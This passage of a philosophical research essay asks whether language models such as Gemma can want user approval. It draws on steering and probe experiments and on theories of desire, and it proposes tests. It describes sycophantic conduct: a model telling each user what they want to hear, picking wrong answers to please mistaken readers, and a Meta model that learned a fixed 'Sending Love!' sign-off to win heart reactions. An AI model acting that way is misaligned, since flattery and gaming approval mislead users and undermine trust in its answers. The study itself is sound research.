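The preference vector might be partly a forecast of approval. Gemma takes its persona from the user's message, so a user who gets the evil persona, Damien Kross, has asked for him and would presumably approve of cruelty. A forecast of that user's approval would change sign, as the vector does. Gilg and colleagues answer a similar objection, that the vector only tracks obedience to the persona prompt, by showing that steering can make the evil persona choose harmless tasks. This doesn't rule out a forecast of approval, because steering could raise the forecast for whichever task it is applied to.

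Two other results count against that reading. The Llama characters had no persona prompt from which to infer what the user wanted. When the researchers steered Gemma strongly towards higher value during ordinary conversation, it turned down some work as beneath it, which is unlikely to please a user.

A small change to another of their tests would help more. When they told the models "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated closely with changes in the models' choices (r ≈ 0.95). The test could be repeated with the model told that the *user* adores cheese. The scores should then rise at least as much as before if the probe predicts approval, but less if it tracks the character's own preference.

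An approval signal needs a similar check across personas, such as the contrarian, whose prompt opens with "Agreement disgusts you." If a model playing the contrarian still predicts Priya's verdicts accurately but stops writing analogies for her, the desire to please her belonged to the assistant character. If it keeps tailoring its explanations to her, the desire is harder to attribute to one role.

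Philosophers also disagree about which entity could have the desire. An abstract on the philosophy directory PhilPeople lists three leading candidates for a mind in a language model. They are, roughly, the model as it runs in one conversation, that running model under a particular persona, and one of the model's personas across conversations. Gilg and colleagues think personas are more likely than models to be beings for whom things can go well or badly, because being one seems to require broadly consistent preferences.

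### Three accounts of wanting

Even if it were clear whose signal it was, a signal about approval need not be a desire for approval. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes three main views of what is essential to a desire: that it leads to action, that it is tied to pleasure, or that it opens us to learning from reward. Showing a desire under the pleasure view would require evidence about feelings, which the tests for an approval signal don't provide.

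Schroeder himself defends the learning view, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) reports their view that to want P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward", where a reward is whatever triggers a specific kind of learning. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wants the smile, probably because it signifies something he wants for its own sake, such as her approval.

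Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system. Arpaly and Schroeder identify a desire by how that system responds when the reward arrives, but Pober objects that this is too late, because a desire has to move us before we get what we want. On his revised theory, wanting something means that the reward system *expects* it to be rewarding, so the sign of a desire is a learning signal in response to cues that predict the reward.

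Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected this option, arguing that predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. Pober replies that desires involve representations anyway, so it is hard to see why they couldn't represent a future reward.

The two accounts correspond to the two places where an approval error can occur. A model that learned only from the error at the user's verdict, a − A(s), would be closer to Arpaly and Schroeder's account, while one that learned from changes in expected approval as it wrote would better fit Pober's.

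In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* questions the whole approach. In psychology, a reward is anything that reinforces behaviour, while in ordinary speech it is something people get for an achievement and are usually glad to have. If the two differ, a theory of reinforcement needn't explain what desire is.

Dispositional views define wanting in terms of action instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the usual version, in which wanting something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Some writers on AI risk use the word similarly. In *Resources for Chapter 3* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it feels anything.

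The standard objection to such views is the case of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on.

According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. The view doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal state, and it allows even very simple creatures to have desires.

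### Three kinds of signal

The theories give different answers depending on what the approval signal does.

| | Only reports expected approval | Changes behaviour within a conversation | Changed the weights in training, but does nothing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward theory | No desire | A desire if approval drives learning | No desire now |
| Dispositional view | No desire | A desire if the model adapts its methods to win approval | Depends on what training left behind |
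| Interpretationism | Depends on behaviour | A desire if that best explains the behaviour | Depends on behaviour |

A signal that only tracks expected approval might help the model predict what the user will type next. The signal could be accurate without the model preferring approval to disapproval. An interpretationist could still say that the model wants approval if its behaviour supported that for other reasons, but the signal wouldn't be evidence for it.

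In the middle column, the reward and dispositional views can disagree. Suppose a model drafts a plain explanation for Priya, registers that she probably won't like it, and adds an analogy. On the dispositional view, this counts as evidence of a desire, because the model acted to get her approval. On the reward view, we would need more evidence, because the model hasn't yet learned anything from reward. The reward view also implies that a creature that can't move or feel could have a desire, provided it can represent things and learn from them in the right way. The preference vector raises the same issue, because it controls which task Gemma chooses, but nobody has shown that it drives learning.

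The last column describes ordinary RLHF if no approval signal survives in the deployed model. Pober compares a desire, on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, to a light bulb wired to a switch, where the switch is a representation of the reward and the light is the learning signal. Once the developer removes the training program, the user's thanks can still activate the representation, but this no longer produces a learning signal, so at most the model and the training program together wanted approval.

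What remains may resemble Radioman. Meta's model learned to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" because goodbyes earned heart reactions. If it says this to everyone, even a user who has complained about it, then it isn't doing whatever it believes will win approval, and on the dispositional view we have no reason to say it wants hearts.

Another version of the dispositional view defines a desire as a state whose function is to produce certain actions, even if it sometimes fails to. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* draws on the idea that a history of learning or selection can give something a function. The goodbye habit survived training because it won hearts, so winning hearts could still be its function after training ended. But on the theories Butlin discusses, part of a desire's function is to motivate action in combination with beliefs, and a habit that operates regardless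 of what the model knows about the user doesn't do that.

Interpretationists have to decide whether a desire for approval explains more than a habit would. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing desires to language models, because a slight change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. One reply they consider is that the varied behaviour comes from a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The model would then say different things to different people because it is telling each what they want to hear.

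Agnes and Carl could test that hypothesis, because a model that wants to please would not agree with both. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that an AI agent's goals often come straight from the user's instructions. So the test should not tell the model to please anyone, or its behaviour may show only that it follows instructions.

### Can a deployed model be rewarded?

According to one objection, the reward theory rules out a desire for approval without any experiment, because the model never encounters a reward. In training, the reward arrives after the forward pass, too late to affect how the network processes that input, and after deployment there is no trainer to give one.

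Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* answers a version of this objection with an example from in-context learning. In algorithm distillation, researchers train a transformer on records of other agents learning by trial and error. The trained network can then connect rewards in its input with earlier observations and actions, and this affects what it does next. Butlin is writing about experiences that feel good or bad, which a system could lack even if it had desires, but the point about reward applies to both. It applies especially well to approval, because a user's thanks are text that the model reads.

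Goldstein and Levinstein give a similar reply to an argument about belief. Some philosophers hold that you believe something only if you could change your mind about it, which seems to mean that a network with fixed weights can't have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such a network revises its representations when the prompt contains new examples. It loses the revision afterwards, but people also forget things.

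Fixed weights are less of a problem for the reward theory than they appear, because the theory is about standing desires, the kind a person keeps while asleep. A standing desire is a lasting feature of how a system is organised, and fixed weights could hold a lasting disposition to treat thanks as a reward whenever they appear. That disposition would remain after a conversation ended, even though what the model learned during the conversation would be lost.

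It is harder to show that the model is learning from *reward* during the conversation. It could treat Tom's verdicts as facts about Tom, which would be as useful for annoying him as for pleasing him. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment that adds a positive approval error when a reader judges an analogy, but instructing the model to annoy that reader. The model should use fewer analogies afterward if the added vector only conveys that the reader liked the analogy, and more if the vector reinforces whatever the model has just done.

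A signal could also guide behaviour without learning. Butlin gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. During a match, its value network scores possible future positions and so influences the next move, even though no reward arrives. Expected approval could guide a model's drafts in the same way, which might count as wanting approval on a dispositional view but not on the reward theory.

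### Approval as an end or as evidence

When Juan's dance partner smiles at a step, he repeats it. Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that he wants her approval for its own sake. But he may instead want to dance well and take her smile as a sign that he got the step right. Finding out that she had learned the wrong steps should make her smile lose its appeal if he wants to dance well, but not if he wants her approval for its own sake.

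The same test works for a model. Suppose it assigns an answer a 60% probability of being correct, and the reader approves of the answer. The table compares a well-informed reader, one who judges at random, and one who holds a common misconception about the question. In each case, the model has accurate information about which kind of reader it has.

| Reader | Approves of right answers | Approves of wrong answers | Change in the model's confidence | Approval error |
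|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 90% | 10% | +0.33 | +0.42 |
| Judges at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.50 |
| Holds the misconception | 10% | 90% | −0.46 | +0.58 |

For the mistaken reader, the predicted probability of approval is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so approval gives an error of 1 − 0.42 = +0.58. But this reader's approval makes the answer less likely to be right, lowering the chance to 0.06/0.42, or 14%. A signal that tracks only what approval implies about correctness should therefore turn negative in the last row, while one that tracks approval itself should be at its highest there. An equally weighted sum of the two would be +0.75, +0.50 and +0.12, shrinking down the table but staying positive.

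The researchers would need to confirm that the model treats the reader as mistaken, for instance by checking its predictions of the reader's verdicts. Otherwise, a persisting signal might only show that the model still treats the praise as accurate.

Even a signal that passes could track approval that the model wants as a means to something else. For example, the model might want approval because a satisfied reader doesn't ask for another draft. To remove that motive, the researchers could tell the model that the conversation ends with the reader's verdict and that nobody will use the verdict. They could then let the model choose between a right answer that the reader will reject and a wrong one that the reader will accept. If the model picks the wrong answer only for readers who hold the misconception, and does so less often when researchers suppress the signal, that would be good evidence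 that the signal makes the model put approval ahead of being right.

Researchers should again run the choice under several personas, because a preference for being right may also depend on the character the model is playing. A model that gives up the truth to please a reader as one character might not do so as another. In both models that Gilg and colleagues studied, the preference probe scored true statements differently from false ones, with a gap of about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. When they told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to −1.84. This is weaker evidence than the evil persona's reversal, because the text encoder's probe also changed sign under an instruction to lie.
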